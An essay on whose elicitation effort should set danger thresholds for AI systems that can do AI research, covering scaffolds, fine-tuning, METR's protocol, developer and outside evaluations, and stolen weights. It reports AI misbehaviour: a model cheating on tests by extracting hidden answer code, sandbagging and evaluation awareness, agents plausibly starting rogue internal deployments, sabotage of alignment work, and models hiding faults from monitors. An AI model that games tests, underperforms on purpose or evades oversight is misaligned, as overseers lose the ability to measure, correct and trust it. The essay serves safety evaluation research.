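# Whose elicitation effort should set the danger threshold for AI that can do research

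## What the danger threshold is and why it depends on who does the eliciting

A danger threshold, in an AI company's safety policy, is the score on the company's own tests at which it must treat a model as dangerous. Companies began publishing such policies in late 2023, and the abilities they watch for include help with biological weapons, skill in cyberattacks and research on AI itself. Research is a difficult case because the companies also hope to hand AI models much of the work of alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. To do so, a company must decide how capable a model may become before using it this way is too risky. It must also express that decision as a test score, even though scores depend a good deal on who runs the test.

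Two teams can test the same model on the same programming problems and get scores several points apart, without either making a mistake, because each connects the model to its own software. The research institute Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, changing only the surrounding software moves the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The Decoder, in its account of Epoch's analysis, reports that scores also vary with the company whose servers the tester uses to reach the model. Both models date from 2025, and the size of the effect may well differ for newer ones.

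A standard scaffold for every model mostly removes such differences from a league table, but it doesn't solve the problem for a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 45, and the model scores 40 with one team and 50 with the other. The developer may carry on if it uses the first score, but must stop or add protections if it uses the second. Standard software would settle which score to record, but a thief, or the model itself once at work, might still get more out of the model than that software does. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations separates tests of whether a model can plausibly produce an ability from tests that compare models under equal conditions. A danger threshold depends on what a model can plausibly do, and the developer still has to decide whose elicitation effort the threshold stands for. That person, group or system is the reference actor.

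### Four ways to draw out an ability

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. Prompting takes the least effort. A tester rewords the instructions, adds worked examples or tells the model to check its answer. A tester can also build a better scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a procedure to follow. Typically, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. More test-time compute, the computing used while the model works, allows the model to reason for longer or make many attempts from which the tester keeps the best. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through extra training on a smaller set of examples or tasks.

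Anyone who can send requests to a model can try new prompts, scaffolds and longer runs. Fine-tuning requires more access, either to a training service that the developer sells or to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model without anyone's permission.

Evaluators inside a company often also work with a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing. They do this because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a test a refusal can look just like an inability.

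One measure of AI ability that bears directly on research is the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, commonly one half, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

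Such a figure is only a lower bound, because it records what one team got from the model with one scaffold and one budget, and a better-equipped team might get more. A danger threshold has to support an upper bound on what other people could get. METR (2024) pointed out that setting an upper bound is hard even for a model that nobody can steal, because a widely deployed model has a great many users, whose clever prompting and tools might achieve things that no evaluator thought to try.

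### The usable band

A developer could avoid the difficulty by keeping AI out of alignment research. The case against this is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up work on still more capable systems. In the other, safe access to capable systems speeds up work on handling them safely. If AI labour drives the first loop while slow and scarce humans do all the work in the second, Carlsmith expects the humans to run out of time, unless safety needs little work or the world holds capabilities back. He calls the project of putting AI labour into the second loop "AI for AI safety".

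The milestone he cares about most is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and he thinks it is probably much easier.

The plan needs models that are capable enough to be useful for alignment research but still below the danger threshold. The range between these two points is the usable band.

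Carlsmith offers a reason to think such a range exists. He expects an AI capable of taking control from humans to also be capable of first-rate alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody will probably have had AIs with the needed research ability for at least some period before any loss of control. This seems a reasonable argument that the research ability comes first, but it doesn't establish how wide the range is, and the period could last only weeks. The argument also applies only to loss of control, and people might be able to do catastrophic damage with a stolen model at a lower level of ability.

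Some researchers reject the idea that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. They suspect that any AI smart enough to solve alignment is smart enough to escape its developers. Others reply that a developer can get useful work out of AIs it does not trust if it guards against them. Carlsmith also lowers the bar for usefulness by separating empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, where they have little to go on beyond thinking hard. AI systems that handle only the empirical part could still do a great deal, including work on how to check conceptual research.

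Work on making AI more capable includes many tasks with a clear metric to improve, which are the easiest to evaluate and so probably the easiest to automate. A model might therefore speed up capabilities research well before it can help with the conceptual parts of alignment. A developer also can't easily train for the useful ability alone, because poor judgement on messy questions and unreliability on tasks without a clear right answer hold back both kinds of research. Progress on either weakness moves a model towards both edges of the band.

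### Danger level and danger threshold

The upper edge combines a real level of ability with a test score. The danger level is how capable the model must be, in the hands of whoever uses it, for the risk of catastrophe to become unacceptable. The danger threshold is the test score at which the developer must act as if the model had reached that level.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) starts with "tripwire capabilities", abilities that would call for strong and perhaps costly protections. To find them, he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. His list includes automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it. He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For weapons, this might mean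 having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers need cheaper tests, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

That last inference depends on elicitation. A model may fail the cheap test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers used a poor scaffold and stopped early. In the second case, someone who worked harder could still get the same model past the limit eval. The elicitation gap is the ability another actor gets from the model divided by the ability the developer's tests show. If the gap is two, a model that tests at half the danger level is at the danger level in that actor's hands, so the developer has to lower its threshold to match. The gap can also be below one, when the other actor is worse at elicitation than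 the developer.

A warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a well-placed threshold will sometimes be crossed while the risk is still low. This may have happened recently at Anthropic, which published a Risk Report in August 2026 with a section on automated research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR has gone further. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, on her reading of Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' findings, the company seems already to have passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". That is one person's reading, and it concerns the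 pace of a whole company's research, which is harder to measure than a model's performance on a fixed test.

The danger level can change because it depends on protections. In the first years of dangerous-capability testing, developers mostly argued that their models were safe because the models could not do dangerous things. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrusted AI, told Transformer for *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that he expected such arguments to fail within a year. Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would instead have to show that the AI cannot do harm while people are watching it closely. Close monitoring raises the danger level for an agent working inside the company, but not for a copy that a thief runs elsewhere after stealing the weights.

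### What makes research ability dangerous

Theft is one route to catastrophe. A rival who steals a model that can do AI research gains research capacity as well as a product, and could use it to speed up a programme with weaker safety practices. There is little direct evidence of how much the rival would gain, but a remark by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is indirect evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he explained why the company had withheld details of how AI speeds up its work. His reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster". He was speaking of know-how, but if a description of the methods would help a rival, a working copy of the model that does part of the research probably would too.

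An agent could also turn its abilities against the developer that runs it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing. Sustaining such a deployment against a determined search would be much harder than starting one. An untrustworthy agent doing alignment research could also sabotage the work, or sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose, and so withhold findings that would help people to control it.

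Progress could also outpace oversight even without theft or a disloyal agent. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. These predictions vary with the models' assumptions, but if they are even roughly right, a developer could go from a harmless system to a dangerous one between two rounds of testing.

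The evidence for how near this is comes largely from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The same month, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

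The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's own figure had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Readers cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

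### Bounding a person and bounding a model

The dangers of theft and of a disloyal agent require different kinds of test. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has drawn this distinction most explicitly. He defines a capability evaluation strictly, as a test that must produce an upper bound on how badly a particular model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that the model plants in a company's code each month. The developer gives the model programming problems that resemble the real work, has a team push it to plant backdoors while solving them, and extrapolates from the results to the real deployment.

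A developer cannot test the real adversary, so it tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. In what Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, the stand-in replaces a person who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to do harm. Whether the stand-in is adequate depends mainly on how its labour and skill compare with the adversary's. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and they can read the same published methods. But they do not outclass the entire machine-learning research community, and Clymer doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for that. Because methods improve after the test, he would have developers repeat it.

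Generalization-bounding elicitation is Clymer's term for bounding what the model might do in deployment, in situations the tests did not cover. The developer uses another version of the model as a stand-in, prepared to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could. Counting the people who do the eliciting does not help with this. If the model is sandbagging, the developer needs reason to think that training has stopped it from doing so on the tasks where it has most to gain. Human examples may also be a poor guide to the model's best methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, and an agent trained to copy the humans might have done worse.

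It is not quite clear which of Clymer's two categories covers an agent that improves its own scaffold. When the agent writes a new tool or launches a hundred copies of itself, it does what a skilled human adversary would do to it, but in deployment, where no evaluator chose the scaffold. A developer worried about such an agent needs a bound on both its behaviour and its skill at eliciting its own capabilities.

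### Three candidates for the reference actor

The table compares three candidates in broad terms. Individual cases vary widely, especially among outside attackers, who range from a customer with a credit card to the intelligence service of a large state.

| Reference actor | Access | Skill | Compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own evaluators | Weights, helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, internal tools | High, with inside knowledge of how the model was made | Potentially very large, but in competition with research and products | Often short, before a decision on release or internal use |
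| Outside attackers | A fine-tuning service, or stolen weights | From amateur to state-level | From a small budget to a national data centre | Open-ended with stolen weights; they can wait for better methods |
| A deployed agent | The tools, code and files of its workplace; its own weights only if security fails | Grows with the model's own ability | Whatever it has been allotted, plus any spare capacity it can reach | As long as the deployment lasts, with many copies working at once |

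No candidate has the best access, the most time and the most compute, so "take the strongest" doesn't yet settle whose effort should set the threshold. A thief who has the weights and years to work on them may lack the chips to run many copies. The developer's staff have the best access but may have only two weeks. An AI agent may have plenty of time and compute but be unable to retrain itself.

Unlike the others, the developer also has something to lose from a high score, which may oblige it to stop using a valuable model. METR raised a related worry in 2024, that an outside evaluator may suspect someone has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. It suggested making active elicitation part of the evaluation, because testers who try to draw out a model's ability are likely to notice if it fails only the expected version of a task.

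## The developer's own evaluators

A developer's evaluators test a model on safe stand-in tasks and use the results to estimate what it could do on real ones. METR described a procedure for this in 2024, in elicitation guidelines and an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. Companies now take several of the same steps but skip some of the harder ones.

### From practice tasks to an estimate of risk

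The evaluators begin by choosing tasks. METR's protocol used tasks that would take a skilled human between a minute and 256 hours. Those of 4 to 16 hours included replicating machine-learning papers and improving an agent's scaffold, both close to real AI research. But METR conceded that the full set measured general skill at engineering and research and was not closely tied to any particular route to catastrophe. The evaluators practise on some tasks and hold the rest back for the final test. Otherwise they could tune the scaffold to a few familiar problems and mistake the result for general ability.

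Next, the developer prepares the model, for which METR asked for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason in writing before it acts, type commands and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for its working memory. Using a helpful-only version of the model avoids refusals. If the developer has several versions of the model or scaffold, it should use whichever performs best. METR published some baseline scaffolds but expected companies to have much better ones.

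Then the evaluators run the practice tasks and read the failed attempts. METR wanted them to separate "spurious" failures, which someone else could easily fix, from "real" ones, which may mark a limit of the model. In a spurious failure, the scaffold might cut off the instructions by mistake, or the model might submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also allowed for trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less may cause more mistakes on other tasks.

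The evaluators keep improving the model and scaffold until they have fixed every spurious failure on the practice tasks and dealt with at least the five biggest causes of failure. Some spurious failures will still occur on the held-back tasks. For each one, the evaluators either fix the fault and rerun the task or count the attempt as a success. They leave real failures as they are. Much of the method's value comes from this shortcut, because it approximates what a more persistent team would get from the model without all of that team's work.

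To turn the results into a score, the protocol groups tasks into levels, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluators average the success rates within each level, add up the averages to get a total S, and convert it to a horizon in hours:

H = 4^S / 60

One of METR's examples is a model that always succeeds on the shortest tasks, succeeds on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and never succeeds on longer tasks. Its total, S, is 3.34, and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. (METR now calculates time horizons differently.) Because S is an exponent, adding 0.5 to it doubles the horizon. If better elicitation raised the success rate from 50% to 75% on tasks of one to four hours, and from 10% to 35% on tasks of four to 16 hours, the horizon would rise from 1.7 hours to 3.4, an elicitation gap of two. A few weeks' extra work on a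 scaffold might plausibly produce that improvement.

Luck also affects the score, since METR found that success can vary a lot between runs even with the same agent and prompt. A developer that needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold should keep rerunning all the tasks until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it.

Getting from the score to the real risk takes three further judgements: what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and how far the score would rise with more training or elicitation. METR tied the last judgement to the decision the developer is about to make. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them, while one that keeps them private has to allow for theft. In effect, the choice of reference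 actor becomes part of a final adjustment to the score, and METR had only rough estimates of how large that adjustment should be. It had measured how much its own elicitation helped, but thought that someone with the weights, or with a more flexible fine-tuning service, could probably do significantly better.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and so don't expect another team to beat their result by much. They also declare that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggested checking these claims afterwards by letting another team try. This seems valuable because another team can show that a particular score was too low, while a general claim to have tried hard is difficult to refute.

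In 2024 METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It warned that the procedure is labour-intensive and that evaluators can underestimate a model by overlooking a fixable weakness, or overestimate it by dismissing a real one as fixable.

### What companies do now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, is a good example of current practice. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots of the model saved during training and on a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score that any of them reached on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

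Anthropic also varied the conditions on a test of designing RNA sequences. It gave each model two hours of tool use, then ran a version with 24 hours, twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and eight scored reports from earlier attempts to learn from. Opus 5 roughly matched or slightly beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model, in the short version, but fell slightly behind on most measures in the longer one. The order of the two models thus depended on how much help they had, which makes it hard to sum up their abilities in a single number.

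The company ran no sessions with expert testers and no uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. That is a sensible way to save effort, but the decision to test less relied on an estimate of ability that came from testing.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much can depend on the way evaluators classify a failure. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign from end to end. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for judging Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 where novel weapons are concerned.

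But excessive checking closely matches METR's example of a trade-off, which evaluators should either patch during the test or seriously try to fix beforehand. A thief would surely try a scaffold that limits the checking. Anthropic had seen the same habit in other work, and its verdict may well be right. Still, the experiment is better evidence of what Opus 5 does by default than of what a determined team could get it to do.

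For AI research, Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5 on two broader judgements. The company had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it did not think the model was close to substituting for its research staff, especially the senior ones. Both judgements depend on how well those staff use the model in their daily work. Skilled researchers who use the model for months may discover more of its abilities than a short test would, but they are trying to get their work done, and none of them has the job of finding the limits of what the model can do.

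Companies must also decide which versions of a product to test. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to Pro, and tests Pro separately when it thinks this setting could materially change the risk. OpenAI therefore has to guess, before testing, where the extra compute will matter.

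### How far the tester's choices move a score

In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reported results with two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
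|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differed in what they preserved between requests. The standard harness kept only the notes that Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

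More reasoning did not make up for the weaker harness. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. An evaluator who had only the standard harness and ran Astra at maximum effort might have thought 62.7% was close to the model's limit.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. People easily mix up the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's own coverage helped spread the comparison, although the lower score came from the standard harness.

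OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its staff explain that Sol's low scores puzzled them because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

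This is evidence of the developer's skill, because its staff knew how they had trained the model to work and could see what the scaffold was doing wrong. It also shows what motivates a developer to look for such problems, since OpenAI was investigating a low score on a test where it wanted a high one. A developer wants low scores on danger tests, so its staff don't have the same reason to question them. A fair check on a developer's effort would be whether it uses scaffolds as good for its danger tests as for the benchmarks it advertises.

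The same work by a model can also receive different scores. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June and got three time horizons from the same data because Sol had cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

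When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated the horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out raised the estimate to 71 hours, but so few of the longest tasks remained that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure.

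It is not obvious which figure a danger threshold should use. A model that finds the answer key has shown some skill, but not whether it can do the task. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, one might call its cheating a spurious failure, to be fixed with a better prompt or some training before another run. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks influence how often models cheat, so a different team might have got a different mix of results.

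METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this conclusion largely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put Sol below the company's lower threshold, High.

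Some choices matter less than this. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks, switched testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The choices that matter most seem to be those that change what the model can remember or what counts as success.

### What the tests have left out

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. A member of its staff explained that this was tolerable given the distance to the threshold. That is partly reasonable, since a model that scores a tenth of the threshold would reach only half of it even if better elicitation raised its score fivefold. But the evaluators measure the distance with the same weak tests, so they need an independent reason to think the elicitation gap is small.

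Models have also moved closer to the danger thresholds. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". METR thinks the company may already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI research. With models this close, an evaluator can't justify leaving out an elicitation technique by saying that the model is far below the threshold.

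Alexa Pan's July 2026 analysis covered task-specific fine-tuning, a more demanding technique that was missing from developers' tests. It involves training the model on tasks like those in the test. A helpful-only model is a weaker substitute because it has been trained only to stop refusing. The omission matters for a danger threshold because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on whatever task they choose.

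Researchers have asked for task-specific fine-tuning since at least 2022. It remains uncommon, probably partly because it takes a lot of work. Evaluators need good examples of each kind of work, time to train, and a fresh set of tasks to confirm that the model has learned a skill and not just memorised answers. They have to do this for every dangerous ability and, ideally, for every new model, often in the few weeks before a release.

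METR foresaw another difficulty in its protocol. When a model crosses a threshold, the sensible response is often to pause and build better tests, because the first ones were crude. But a developer that rewrites its tests then is under great pressure to write ones the model will fail. METR thought independent experts, and where possible the public, should scrutinise the new tests and results.

### When the model may not be trying

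The procedure so far assumes that the model does its best once the refusals and faulty software have been dealt with. A model that sandbags would break this assumption. To sandbag only during tests, it would need to tell them from ordinary work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that if testers miss the underperformance, the developer may underestimate the model's danger and release it without the safeguards, monitoring and access limits it would otherwise have used. METR saw some of the prerequisites for selective sandbagging in Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

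Developers look for sandbagging mainly by reading what models write while they work. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It randomly sampled 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each record for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, including any sign that the model had considered these.

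This kind of check catches a model that sandbags and writes about it. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true, and fears it would fail exactly when the stakes are highest. The assumption does seem fragile, though it may hold for now. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some misbehaviour.

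METR drew similar reassurance from Sol. The model's faults were fairly overt, and OpenAI had caught them through its monitoring and reported them, which suggested that it would notice worse ones too. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

Evaluators can use training to test for hidden ability without relying on what the model writes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, examined when fine-tuning would restore the abilities of models that the researchers had deliberately made to underperform. One of the researchers described fine-tuning as very effective. It recovered the hidden ability easily when there were good demonstrations. It also worked with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts,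 but it worked poorly when those attempts gave little signal. Prompting is less dependable. In other experiments, it recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task.

The researcher took these results as slight evidence that sandbagging may not be a major problem. That seems fair for tasks such as programming, where a computer can mark the answer. The results are less reassuring for alignment research, because its conceptual part has few agreed examples of success and no automatic marking. That leaves the least to train on in the area where a developer would most like to know what the model can do.

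The experiments also differ from a real test in that the researchers knew the ability was there and could tell when they had recovered all of it. A developer testing a new model doesn't know whether the ability is there. If fine-tuning brings no improvement, the ability may be absent, or the training may have failed for an ordinary reason, such as needing more examples than the evaluators have. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives more weight to these ordinary failures than to a model that deliberately resists its training. So even a tester with full access can report that its strongest methods found nothing more, but can't show that nothing more exists.

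### Outside evaluators

METR suggested letting another team try to beat the developer's score, and outside evaluators are the natural team to do it. The best known are METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They have less access than the developer's own staff, and the developer sets the terms. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version through an online service. It also supplied the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and written answers to questions about risk. This is much more than a customer gets, but METR didn't list the weights or a fine-tuning service among what it received. An evaluator with this access can try prompts, scaffolds and longer runs, so its score indicates what a very capable customer could get from the model, but it is weaker evidence of what a thief could get by retraining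 it.

Evaluators have to rely on the developer for information they can't check themselves. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in 2025, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model and how well it had elicited the model's abilities. METR had introduced a checklist of such questions with GPT-5, and says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The developer could still be honestly mistaken about its own elicitation.

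Evaluators are also often short of time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Many of the model's failures looked fixable, and small changes to the scaffold were still bringing large improvements when METR's access ended.

The evaluators' independence also has limits. METR takes no payment, but it accepts free access and computing credit. It tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says that they checked only for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also relies on developers'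 goodwill to do its evaluations. Of the 15 reports listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen), whose weights anyone can download.

Access has improved recently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. This access matters a great deal for AI research because a developer can use a model for its own research long before selling it, so a test just before release would come too late.

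UK AISI has a narrower role in the published record. For Opus 5, it ran cyberattack exercises on simulated networks and some tests of the model's alignment, while Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. UK AISI also wrote Inspect, the free testing software that METR now uses. Using the same software makes it easier for one team to repeat another's work.

### What the developer's effort has in its favour

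The developer's own effort is the easiest of the three to document. Evaluators can record the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and the reason for each failure. METR designed its procedure so that a third party could use those records to confirm that the evaluators had tried to fix each remaining failure or could not have foreseen it. Nobody can audit a thief's effort this way, or that of a customer who never publishes what they did.

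A developer can also run the same tasks with the same scaffold on each new model and see how quickly the scores rise, even if every score is too low by some unknown amount. If that amount stays roughly constant, the trend still gives useful warning. It may not, as Astra and Sol showed, but the developer can rerun old models with a new scaffold and measure the difference.

The strongest practical argument for relying on the developer's own evaluators is that their results are available before the decision. METR intended its protocol to be feasible for a small team in about a month, for a few million dollars, which is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Results from a thief or a deployed agent would come only after the theft or deployment, too late to use in setting a threshold.

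If a model is used only for alignment research inside the company, the developer's score may be close to the right measure without much adjustment. The people drawing out the model's abilities are the evaluators' own colleagues, who have the same tools and much the same knowledge, so the score roughly measures what they could get from it. This holds as long as nobody steals the model and it doesn't find better ways to use its own abilities.

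## Outside attackers with fine-tuning access or stolen weights

An outsider can retrain a developer's model through a fine-tuning service or with a copy of the weights. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples or tasks, the developer trains a private version of the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that version. The developer may have published the weights, or a thief may have stolen them.

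A developer that sells fine-tuning still holds the model, so it can screen the training examples, limit how much training each customer buys, watch what customers do with the result and close their accounts. Developers already use some of these powers over ordinary customers. After people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Such responses work only if the developer notices the misuse, which may be harder with AI research than with weapons because a customer building a dangerous AI system asks for much the same help as someone building a harmless one.

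A developer can fairly easily put a bound on what a fine-tuning customer could do. Its staff can use the service with the same training methods and limits as a customer and see how far they get. If the result worries them, the developer can tighten the limits, even after launch. The developer also decides how flexible the service is, which METR thought could significantly affect the results.

Someone with the weights can retrain the model as much as they want without being monitored. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that misuse is harder to monitor when weights are widely available than when people use a model through an online service. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such open models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

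Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can apply methods that other people invent after the theft. When OpenAI's staff nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, they changed only the software around the model. A thief who had Sol's weights could have read about the fix and used it. So a developer testing what a thief could do with its model has to allow for methods that don't exist yet. As long as the weights stay secure, it can test again as methods improve.

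An outsider without fine-tuning access or stolen weights can still train a different model on the outputs of the developer's model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, used this method to close about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry ability between an open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

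Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has the same access as someone who stole them. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, so its staff first tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Their study is the most direct public evidence on this question.

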